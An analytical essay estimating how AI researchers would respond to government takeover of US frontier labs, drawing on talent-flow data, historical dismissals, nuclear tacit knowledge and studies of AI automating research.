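The best recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that traces careers through public information. In August 2026 it tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers, executives and interns. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At least 60% therefore moved to another large American AI developer. The published figures don't break down the rest, who went to other companies, start-ups and elsewhere.

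Some of the field's best-known people made similar moves. In June Noam Shazeer, who co-led the Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Google had paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced that he was joining Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. In August Jeff Dean, the executive who Alexander Turner had hoped would confront Google over military work, left with three senior colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop.

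Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash offers from rivals, shares in companies about to go public, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and low morale. They did not mention the Pentagon contract. DeepMind had also tightened its publication rules, with a six-month embargo on some papers, and Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that its staff losses grew at about the same time. But 39% of those who left went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which also keep important details of their models secret, so a wish to publish can hardly explain those moves.

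Rivals could hire a large group of departing researchers. According to Zeki, the sector's research and engineering hiring is growing by 23% a year. If staff numbers at the ten companies grow at a similar rate, they will need about 4,800 more people in the next year. A group of 1,000 researchers from a nationalized lab would fill about a fifth of those jobs.

### If the state controlled every lab

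Start-ups would be the nearest substitute for a rival lab. Investors now put large sums into start-ups whose famous founders have no product. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. But start-ups can struggle to keep their staff. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost several senior researchers back to OpenAI in January, which Fortune (2026) took as a sign of how hard it is for new labs to compete with established ones.

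After a general takeover, start-ups would face less competition from rivals that pay more, but the government would be a greater threat to them. If a start-up trained a frontier model, officials would have the same reasons to seize the company as they had to seize OpenAI, and investors would know this before putting money in. Companies working on robots or drug design would be safer from seizure than those building general models.

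Universities offer the freedom to publish and choose problems, but not the computing power of a large AI lab. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 87 notable AI models from industry in 2025 and one from academia. Universities also hire slowly and have few posts, so they could take some of the most distinguished researchers but not a whole department. Trading firms, chip designers and drug companies could hire more of the others, who would use their skills on different work. Researchers who had already sold enough shares could stop working, at least for a while.

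### Countries of origin and work

Studies of international movement define a "top" AI researcher very differently. Some count anyone with a paper at the NeurIPS conference, which accepts between a fifth and a quarter of submissions, and use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. Stanford HAI uses a much broader group from Zeki, made up of people outside China with visible work such as papers, data or models. This group includes 220,520 people in the United States alone. Both methods can miss a frontier lab's most valuable engineer if that person publishes nothing.

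China's share has grown quickly in the NeurIPS figures. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025) gives the results for 2019 and 2022. The Economist applied the same method to 600 randomly chosen papers from 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors.

| Conference year | Worked at US institutions | Worked at Chinese institutions | First degree from China |
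|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% | 29% |
| 2022 | 42% | 28% | Nearly half |
| 2025 | 32% | 37% | 51% |

The conference accepted over 5,000 papers in 2025, several times as many as in 2019, so the falling American share does not mean fewer researchers work in the United States. The table probably exaggerates China's lead because, as The Economist points out, Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while many of America's best researchers work in labs that publish little.

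Chinese-born researchers who were already established in the United States have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang took the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and worked at US institutions, and looked them up again in 2025. They found 87 still at US institutions, ten at Chinese ones and three elsewhere. US institutions therefore lost about 2.3% of the group a year, over a period that included the China Initiative, the pandemic and long visa delays. Six of the 87 were still students or postdocs, and the rest were split almost evenly between companies and universities.

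The ten who went to China were few but influential. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Two others took leading jobs at large technology companies, and five became professors at some of the country's top universities.

The Economist's figures seem to contradict this, but they cover different people. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with a foreign graduate degree, 28% were back in China in 2025, up from 12% in 2019. The Economist compared a different set of researchers each year, including many who had gone home straight after graduating, whereas Sheehan and Zhuang followed one group that already worked in America. New graduates have become more willing to return, but established researchers may not have. Younger Chinese researchers also leave home less often. Of authors with a Chinese first degree, 68% worked in China in 2025, compared with about a third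 in 2019.

The Hoover Institution examined the 356 researchers named on the seven main papers from DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies. Over half had never studied or held a post outside China, and most of those who had trained in the United States had gone back. Because everyone in the sample had worked on a Chinese company's papers, the study provides very little evidence about how many Chinese researchers leave American labs, though it is sometimes read as showing a large return from America.

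Scientists trained in the United States fairly often leave at some point in their careers. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) linked dissertations to later publications and found that 10% of scientists and engineers with US doctorates were publishing abroad within five years, and 25% within 15. Among those with dissertations on AI, the 15-year figure was between 20% and 30%. Of recent graduates who left within five years, about half went to Asia and a third to Europe. The data cover only people with at least five publications, which excludes many who joined companies.

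Fewer people now come to replace them. Stanford HAI's summary reports an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, but the chart behind the figure shows arrivals minus departures, so more departures could account for part of the fall. This net flow peaked at 325 in 2022 and was 26 in 2025. If these are monthly averages, as they appear to be, the United States still gained about 300 people in 2025 from countries other than China.

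### Possible countries of destination

The table shows the size and net flow of each country's AI workforce, according to Stanford HAI data. The last column gives the number of notable AI models released in 2025.

| Country | AI authors and inventors | Net flow per month | Notable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +26.0 | 50 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +5.2 | 1 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −7.1 | 1 |
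| France | 18,820 | +0.1 | 1 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | −2.6 | Not listed |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | +3.1 | Not listed |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | +2.6 | Not listed |
| China | Not covered | Not covered | 30 |

Britain is the most likely choice for people who want to keep doing frontier research. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Shehadi (2026) reports in *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* that Anthropic called the city one of its "most important research and commercial hubs outside the US" when it expanded there in April. OpenAI pays its London staff enough that researchers need not take a large pay cut, and the Global Talent visa does not require a job offer. But most of these jobs are at American-owned companies. If the US government controlled Google, it would also control DeepMind, and the June directive against Anthropic applied to foreign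 staff in every country. A researcher who wanted to escape US government control would need a British-owned employer such as Ineffable Intelligence, and few of those have enough computing power.

The British government saw an opportunity in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. National Technology News' *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute* describes proposals ranging from a larger London office to a second stock-market listing there. Britain might be less welcoming to hundreds of people fleeing an American national security program, since it relies on the United States for intelligence and chips. British ministers can also block or undo sales of AI companies on security grounds.

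Canada has nearly as many AI researchers as Britain, but more left than arrived in 2025. It is close to the United States, most of its people speak English, and its government has wanted to attract foreign workers from the US for years. In 2023 it offered work permits to people on US H-1B visas, and closed the program within two days after receiving 10,000 applications. Toronto's Cohere trains its own large models, but Canada has no employer on the scale of OpenAI, and its economy depends so heavily on the United States that its government could hardly ignore pressure from Washington.

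France has the European Union's strongest independent lab, Mistral, which former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in 2023. According to Zeki, Mistral and Anthropic gained the most as DeepMind's share of research hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% to under 19%. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research lab, left Meta in late 2025 and based his new company in Paris. EU law regulates AI products but does not assign researchers to projects. However, Mistral works with the French armed forces, so someone who left an American lab over military work might face the same problem there. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025) reports that both companies are looking for more space in Dublin, but researchers who joined them there would still have an American employer. DW's *AI* (2026) reports that in March a German politician proposed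 bringing Anthropic to Europe, calling it a "once-in-a-lifetime chance."

China is the only other country with several labs near the frontier, though it has fewer advanced chips than the United States. Its AI companies attracted $12.4 billion of private investment in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*. The Qiming Plan, a state program to bring back scientists, offers salaries of over $100,000, research grants and help with housing. Moving to China would make little sense for someone who objected to state control, because its own AI staff may need permission to travel. A Chinese citizen whom a nationalized American lab had dismissed for lack of a clearance would have much more reason to go. Early-career researchers who had returned to China told The Economist that the job market, interesting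 work and being near family outweighed the long hours and fierce competition.

The Gulf states have money, low taxes, long residence permits and big plans for data centers. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates each gained researchers in 2025, but only a few dozen. The state or a ruling family backs most of the large AI employers there, and their best chips come from American companies under US export licenses. Singapore has one of the world's highest concentrations of AI researchers and a visa for high earners, and DeepMind opened a research lab there in November 2025. But Singapore is a small market, and foreign companies do much of the frontier work there.

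Demand for AI researchers may grow outside the United States, partly because of the US government's own actions. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes other countries' efforts to build AI that the US government cannot switch off. Such projects would create jobs for people leaving American labs. But governments want these projects in order to control the technology themselves, so a researcher who left a lab controlled by one government could easily end up working for another.

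### Recruitment schemes since 2025

Other countries began recruiting American scientists soon after the Trump administration cut research funding in 2025. Scoles (2026) reports in *The U.S. is losing its scientists. These countries are cashing in* that the European Union is spending hundreds of millions on recruitment programs, including Choose Europe for Science, and that there are about 100 national and regional programs as well. Canada is spending over $1 billion to recruit foreign scientists and bring Canadians home, and hopes to attract more than 1,000 people. Britain's main new fund has £54 million, which should pay for 60 to 80 researchers and their teams.

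Figures on applications are easier to find than figures on arrivals. Aix-Marseille University in France received nearly 300 applications for about 20 places in 2025, so more than nine in ten applicants could not have moved through that scheme. A low number of arrivals may therefore reflect a shortage of places as much as a lack of interest. Kenneth Long, a particle physicist, moved to France in February 2026 through a program of the country's national research center. There are many other individual cases, but no official body appears to have published the total number of arrivals across all the schemes.

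An industry coalition that campaigns for research funding says more than half of US states have lost scientists to foreign recruitment programs. That would be true even if only 26 scientists had left, each from a different state. *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, acknowledges that nobody can yet quantify the overall change.

Nearly all these programs recruit for universities and public institutes. They would suit an AI researcher who wanted to publish again and could afford the lower pay, but they do not provide a frontier lab's computing power. To attract whole teams from a nationalized lab, a country would need to offer them chips.

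### Intentions and departures after the 2025 cuts

The science cuts offer a rough test of whether people who talk about leaving do so. In March 2025 the journal *Nature* polled more than 1,600 scientists in the United States, and 75% said they were considering leaving the country, as did 78% of the 1,030 postdocs and PhD students among them. The poll probably attracted worried readers, as the survey of scientists of Chinese descent did. Applying for a job takes more effort than answering a poll, and *Nature* found that US scientists submitted nearly a third more applications for foreign jobs in early 2025 than a year before (cited in Hamilton 2026, *After Trump's re-election, these U.S. scientists found jobs in the U.K*).

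A better-designed survey found a smaller but still large change. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, asked 916 PhD students and postdocs in biomedical labs how likely they were to stay in the United States and how likely they had thought this was six months earlier. The share who thought they would probably stay fell by 21 percentage points. Almost a quarter of those who had previously expected to stay no longer did (Harvard Gazette, 2026). The survey may exaggerate the change, because people who are upset may remember their earlier plans as firmer than they were.

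The clearest evidence of actual departures concerns physicists. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) uses an annual American Institute of Physics survey of where new PhDs live in the winter after they graduate. The share of foreign citizens who had left the US rose from 16% for the class of 2024 to 29% for the class of 2025, the largest one-year increase in three decades of data. Among US citizens, the share rose from about 5% to almost 12% over two years.

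| Group | Fall in intention to stay (biomedicine) | Rise in actual departures (physics) |
|---|---|---|
| US citizens | 16 points | 7 points |
| Foreign citizens | 31 points | 13 points |

In both groups, actual departures rose by a little under half as much as intentions to stay had fallen. The fields differ, so this ratio is only a rough guide. The physicists were also about to change jobs anyway, and some may have taken two-year posts abroad and plan to return. An AI lab researcher with a house and a partner's career to consider would be less likely to leave. Still, departures rose, and foreign citizens left at more than twice the rate of Americans.

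Some of those who left objected to government control of their work. Christine Stawitz quit the US government's ocean and weather agency after it asked her to remove references to climate change and diversity from websites, and now develops research software at the University of Birmingham in England. An AI researcher under state control would be in a position more like hers than like that of a scientist who lost a grant, though AI labs pay much better and their staff have many more job options in their own country.

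New international enrollment at US colleges and universities fell by 17% in fall 2025, according to *Scientific Talent in America* (2026), a paper from the AAU, an association of research universities.

### Illustration: 1,000 departing researchers

Suppose 1,000 researchers have resigned or lost their jobs after a takeover. Of these, 700 are US citizens or permanent residents, 200 are citizens of countries other than China on temporary visas, and 100 are Chinese citizens on temporary visas. For each destination, the table gives the percentage of each group assumed to go there, in the order above, and the resulting number of people.

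| Destination | One lab controlled (%) | People | All labs controlled (%) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival frontier lab in the US | 65 / 60 / 50 | 625 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| US start-up | 15 / 5 / 5 | 120 | 35 / 10 / 5 | 270 |
| US university | 5 / 5 / 5 | 50 | 15 / 15 / 10 | 145 |
| Another US industry | 5 / 5 / 5 | 50 | 25 / 20 / 15 | 230 |
| No paid work | 5 / 0 / 0 | 35 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 70 |
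| Another country | 5 / 25 / 35 | 120 | 15 / 55 / 70 | 285 |

The percentages are guesses. The first-row figure for the case where one lab is under control is based on the 60% of DeepMind leavers who went to three rivals. The table assumes that people on temporary visas emigrate more often because they have only 60 days to find a new sponsor. It also assumes that the government lets rivals hire the leavers and lets everyone else go where they like.

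In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, ten out of 13 leavers went to China. If Chinese citizens who emigrate choose China at the same rate, about 27 people would go there and 93 would emigrate elsewhere if the state controlled one lab. If it controlled all the labs, about 54 would go to China and 231 elsewhere.

Emigration more than doubles when the government controls every lab, but this comparison assumes that 1,000 people leave this lab in both cases. Many people who would have left for a rival would stay if there were no rival to join. If control of every lab halved the number of departures, about 143 people would emigrate from this lab, not many more than the 120 who would emigrate if it were the only lab under control. The country could still lose far more people, because researchers would also be emigrating from every other lab.

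The estimate in the start-up row is the least certain. If the government also barred start-ups from training large models, and a third of the 270 people in that row went abroad as a result, emigration would rise from 285 to 375.

### Whether an exodus would bring restrictions

Even if a president could keep a company in the country, its employees might still leave steadily, one at a time. American officials have shown little interest in stopping people who leave US labs for Mistral.

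The opposing view is that the government tolerates these moves because they are rare. When only a few people leave each month, officials have no single event to react to. If 200 researchers joined one foreign lab in the same week, Congress would demand a response, and the takeover would already have shown that the administration considered their knowledge vital to national security. The government has acted against individuals before, including Americans working in Chinese chip plants in 2022.

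The first view seems right about scattered moves, and the second about sudden, organized ones. If the 285 emigrants in the illustration left over a year, about 24 would leave each month, going to several countries, and officials might not notice most of them. But officials would probably notice a few senior people leaving for a Chinese lab, and could tighten the rules for everyone in response.

If the state controlled only one lab, most of the researchers who left would be at American rivals, so stopping people at the border would do little good. The government might instead take over the rivals too, which could bring the researchers back or at least restore its control over their work. Researchers who expected this would have less reason to join a rival and more reason to go abroad at once. The prospect of travel limits would also encourage researchers to go abroad early, and a government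 that debated such limits in public for six months could cause much of the emigration it was trying to prevent.

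## What a laboratory loses when researchers leave

When many researchers resign, the harm to a laboratory depends on what they knew and how soon others could do their work. To measure this harm, economists have studied scientists who died suddenly or whom a government dismissed for reasons unrelated to their research. Comparing laboratories that lose people with those that don't is a poor method, because people tend to leave places that are already in trouble.

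### Sudden deaths and Nazi dismissals

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) identified 112 scientists who had died suddenly while still active in research, from a group of 10,349 of the most successful life scientists in the United States. On average, each had written papers with 47 faculty members at US medical schools. The study matched these coauthors with similar scientists whose star collaborators were still alive and compared how the two groups' output changed.

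The coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% relative to that of the matched scientists and stayed lower. Across 47 coauthors, the loss equals the output of two to four average coauthors, in addition to the papers the star would have written.

The coauthors seem to have suffered more from losing the star's ideas than from losing the star's connections. Those who worked on topics closely related to the star's lost more than the rest, but coauthors of stars with influence over government funding did not lose more than other coauthors. Close and recent collaborators lost only slightly more than others, a difference that could be due to chance, so the star's absence from current projects can't explain most of the effect.

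A field can gain from a star's absence even if the star's collaborators lose. Azoulay and two coauthors later found that after a star died, scientists who had never worked with the star published 8% more in the affected fields (summarized in Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists*, 2015). Many were newcomers, and an unusually large share of their extra papers became highly cited. They could move in because the field was open to them, but a laboratory that required clearances would keep most such people out.

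Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger shock, the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome academics, which began in April 1933. Some German departments soon lost many of their scientists, while others lost none. An early version of his *Peer Effects in Science* found that professors did not become less productive when they lost excellent colleagues in their department, though having good coauthors mattered a great deal to their productivity.

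Doctoral students suffered more. In Waldinger's 2010 study of mathematicians, a one-standard-deviation fall in the quality of a department's faculty made its students 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points less likely ever to become full professors.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effects of the dismissals with those of Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the decline persisted. Departments that lost 10% of their buildings saw output fall by only 0.05 standard deviations, and they recovered. Losing star professors did the most harm, as Clarivate notes. The remaining professors worked as well as before, so the lasting decline probably came from losing the dismissed scientists' own work and replacing them with weaker scientists.

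A frontier AI lab might suffer more than these departments did. Its researchers can't easily write papers with people outside, so their most important collaborators are usually their immediate colleagues, and losing collaborators is what did the harm in both sets of studies. Unlike a researcher who dies, one who resigns can also improve a rival's models. On the other hand, frontier AI research needs computers worth billions of dollars, while a mathematician in 1933 needed little equipment. A government that seized a lab's data centers would therefore hold something far more important to research than the buildings in Waldinger's study.

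### Know-how that documents leave out

Researchers who leave take with them tacit knowledge, or know-how that documents do not fully record. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, can be "stored, copied and transferred by impersonal means," according to a definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that bomb design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, so if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb.

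Other countries struggled to copy the first American bomb, even with inside knowledge of it. More than twenty members of the British team had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. They knew what the finished parts should be like but often not how to make them. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, British planners had expected to need fewer than 400 people for all their atomic research, but by 1952 they had over 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The British copy took five years, longer than the original. The Soviet team had a detailed description from a spy and still needed four years. When its leader asked for 70 people to start the design laboratory, officials wondered why he wanted so many, but he ended up needing many times that number.

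Tacit knowledge still mattered in the 1990s, even though American nuclear weapon designers had computer programs of up to a million lines. Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore insisted in interviews that the programs did not replace human judgment. Mackenzie and Spinardi estimate in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the United States had a few dozen fully experienced designers at most.

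There are good objections to this argument, several of which MacKenzie raises himself. Nearly every country had to produce its own plutonium or uranium as well as design a bomb, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The American designers had a motive for stressing judgment, because it helped them argue against a ban on nuclear tests, though the minority who favored a ban agreed with them about judgment. Machines can take over what was once a manual skill, and just knowing that something is possible saves a newcomer much effort. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes a 1960s experiment in which Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They succeeded on paper, but nobody asked them to build the bomb.

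The Soviet Union, France and China all built bombs without extensive personal contact with an earlier successful design team, so a determined state can recreate tacit knowledge if it has several years to spare. That delay is tolerable for a weapon that will stay useful for decades, but it would do much more harm in AI, where a model stays at the frontier for only a few months. A government that took over an AI lab would have the code, the trained models and probably most of the staff. It would therefore start with far more than the Soviet team had, but it would have to fill any gaps much faster.

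### A lab's decline in five steps

jhallard, the former employee of a frontier lab, thinks the know-how there is at least as hard to seize. Experiments sometimes succeed for reasons nobody can explain, and managers bet large training runs on judgment and luck. In jhallard's thought experiment, the government compels Anthropic to produce a version of Claude that no longer refuses to help with surveillance or automated killing. The company delivers it and then falls apart in five steps. The events are invented, but jhallard argues that the mechanisms are real, so each step deserves a separate test.

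A laboratory could plausibly begin to lose output before anyone resigns, as researchers quietly slow down. Officials might not notice, because they can see benchmark scores and compliance records but not which lab will be ahead in six months. Whether researchers slow down depends largely on whether they support what the government wants. The staff of Los Alamos, for example, moved to a six-day week in 1950 without being ordered to.

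The resignations of three or four senior alignment researchers come next. About as many people are known to have resigned from Google in 2026, but nobody has shown that their leaving noticeably slowed its work. The scenario also depends on the right people leaving, and it is harder to predict who will leave than how many.

The resignations force a reorganization. New managers have to learn fragile systems that only their predecessors understood, and the disruption spreads to teams that had nothing to do with the government's order. Laboratories seem able to survive this. Los Alamos replaced its division leaders mostly from its own ranks, and OpenAI was still at the frontier in early 2026 by jhallard's own account, almost two years after losing its chief scientist. The larger danger is that the people who leave will strengthen a competitor. OpenAI also survived the departure of the group that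 founded Anthropic, but Anthropic became one of its strongest competitors.

However, some star researchers may be worth less at another laboratory. jhallard notes that Meta hired top researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and had still not rejoined the leading labs, and attributes a team's success partly to its particular mix of people. If so, breaking up a team would destroy some of its value, and competitors that hired its members would not gain all of the rest.

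The fourth step is a fall in investment. Frontier labs have signed contracts for computing power worth billions or tens of billions of dollars, and they count on raising more money to pay for them. In the scenario, investors see that the government might requisition the company's technology, so its valuation drops and it can no longer raise enough. The government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats and more classified work. Employee shares lose their value, and the people who came for the money leave too, after those who left on principle.

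Events in 2026 count against this step. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and the Commerce Department temporarily took two of its models off the market, yet by November the company had completed a very successful stock-market listing, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Investors may have trusted the courts to protect the company, and an actual seizure would probably frighten them much more. But a government that seized a lab could pay its bills directly, so the lab would no longer depend on investors.

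Finally, the lab loses its lead. If it starts *L* months ahead of a rival and works at a fraction *s* of the rival's speed, its lead will last

L ÷ (1 − s) months

jhallard puts the American lead over Chinese labs at about seven months in early 2026. A lab working 10% more slowly than its Chinese rivals would keep that lead for 70 months, but one working at half their speed would lose it in 14. American rivals are much closer. With a one-month lead over them, even a 10% slowdown would put the lab behind within a year. The frontier would then move to another American company, which would be a failure for the officials who seized the lab but a much smaller loss for the country.

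The whole sequence is less likely than any one of its steps. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, all five would happen about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). But a bad enough slowdown would make the lab lose its lead without any resignations or trouble with investors.

### Two arguments that a state could run a lab

In a post on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders doubt that AI research needs private companies. If OpenAI or Anthropic failed, they would split it in two. A public body like a national laboratory would do the research, and regulated utilities would run the data centers. They point out that Congress already oversees about $200 billion of research and development, and that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI labs. They would pay researchers on civil-service terms and let anyone unhappy with those terms go elsewhere.

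Schneier and Sanders's plan accepts departures that jhallard would consider disastrous, partly because they want useful, open models and less duplicated training, and reject the race to build artificial general intelligence. A lab that isn't racing can take a year to replace someone. Their plan also applies only after the market has rejected the companies, when rivals might have little money for hiring. A government that seized a thriving lab to stay ahead of China would have neither advantage. The national laboratories are also a weak precedent for civil-service pay, since most of them do not use the federal pay scale.

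Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects the state to join the race and lead it. He worked at OpenAI and now runs an AI-focused hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025). In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that a government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would "more-or-less 'voluntarily'" merge, perhaps under contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, where they would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave."

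He thinks this will happen because scientists, executives and officials will come to agree that AI is about to become a decisive weapon, as physicists did about the atomic bomb. If researchers believed that, many would probably join, as their predecessors did in 1943. Merging the labs would also remove the private rivals that objectors could otherwise move to. But the surveys of AI professionals found that a greater foreign threat mainly encourages people who already like defense work, and his forecast gives little attention to those who would refuse.

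The move could be slow. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* predicts that a secret AI project would screen people more intensively than the Manhattan Project did, and says that a standard background check can take months or years. The government could let people start work before their checks were finished, but this would weaken security, which Aschenbrenner gives as a main reason for the project.

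### What AI can already do in the lab

All these arguments assume that a lab will keep needing its researchers about as much as it does today, but AI already does a growing share of their work. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup. The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot see how well that evidence supports the estimate.

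METR also tests public models on tasks that skilled people have done, and measures each task's difficulty by how long the person took. In METR's original results, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks whose answers could not be checked automatically. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI models, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports.

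A study from October looked more closely at scientific judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model decided which experiments to run and what the results meant, while a separate coding agent carried them out, so that programming skill would not affect the score. The study compared each model with the best attempt by any of the human experts on each problem (24 experts took part in all) and scored it as

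computing power the expert needed ÷ computing power the model needed for the same result

A model that scores 2 needs half as much computing power as the expert, so better judgment has the same effect as more computers. A government that lost its best experimenters could make up for part of the loss with a high-scoring model.

Neither study tests whether a lab could manage without its senior researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn count choosing a problem as part of research taste, but TasteVal supplies the problem. METR's tasks also start with an assignment from a person. In both studies, the human experts worked on tasks that were new to them. A senior researcher at a frontier lab may remember years of failed training runs on the lab's own systems, and the tests leave out that advantage.

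There is a little evidence on how well AI models choose research problems. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposed AI safety studies, in which a model must pick the study in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60% at its highest effort setting, compared with 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so this score is barely distinguishable from chance. *rTaste* (2026) cites similar weaknesses, including poor judgment about when there is enough evidence to stop. In blind comparisons, however, experts have rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones.

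These weaknesses may not last, because models have improved quickly on most abilities that researchers could measure. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded from METR's assessment that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, although a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Such a shortage would help a government in one way, because it can seize computers more easily than it can keep people.

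### How automation changes the threat to leave

If AI can do most of the research, a state needs fewer people and can worry less about resignations. jhallard concedes this and calls employee leverage a "depreciating asset." A lab with 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under government pressure, but one where 15 executives oversee automated research looks much like a defense contractor. The government knows how to handle executives, whom it can replace or threaten with personal liability. It might therefore get what it wants by waiting, though jhallard thinks political pressure will push it to act sooner.

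As AI improves, researchers' threat to leave could become stronger before it weakens. When AI doubles a lab's pace, the lab loses twice as much progress in a month of confusion. A researcher who picks the right problem now directs thousands of AI agents as well as a small team, so a bad replacement can waste far more computing power. In late 2026, models are better at coding than at tasks that need judgment, which makes the people who choose what to study especially valuable.

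jhallard considers the possibility that the last 50 people in the building will have judgment nobody can replicate, and so keep enormous leverage. Whether they could use it depends on how many of them would go and what it would cost to keep them. Suppose that each irreplaceable person has a 5% chance of leaving in the year after a takeover, independently of the others, and that a bonus of $15 million would persuade any of them to stay. The figures are invented.

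| Irreplaceable people | Expected departures | Chance that nobody leaves | Cost of bonuses for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | Under 0.01% | $3 billion |
| 50 | 2.5 | 8% | $750 million |
| 15 | 0.75 | 46% | $225 million |

A government can keep a smaller group much more easily, because it can afford to pay everyone and can negotiate with each person separately. But each departure does more damage, and a small group can more easily agree to leave together. Fifty people who share an objection and already have enough money would be in a stronger position than the table indicates, because they would not decide independently and the bonuses might not tempt them.

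Researchers' position would weaken if AI learned to do their work. A lab that records the instructions its researchers give their AI agents is already turning some of their tacit knowledge into data it can use to train a model, and a government could require it to record more. But researchers who expected a takeover would have a reason to keep their best ideas out of those records.

The people who judge whether a new model is safe may be among the last who are irreplaceable, because their work is hard to score automatically. jhallard also expects them to resign first. A government that lost them might see no change in its benchmark results, and could keep building more powerful models with fewer people able to tell it when to stop.
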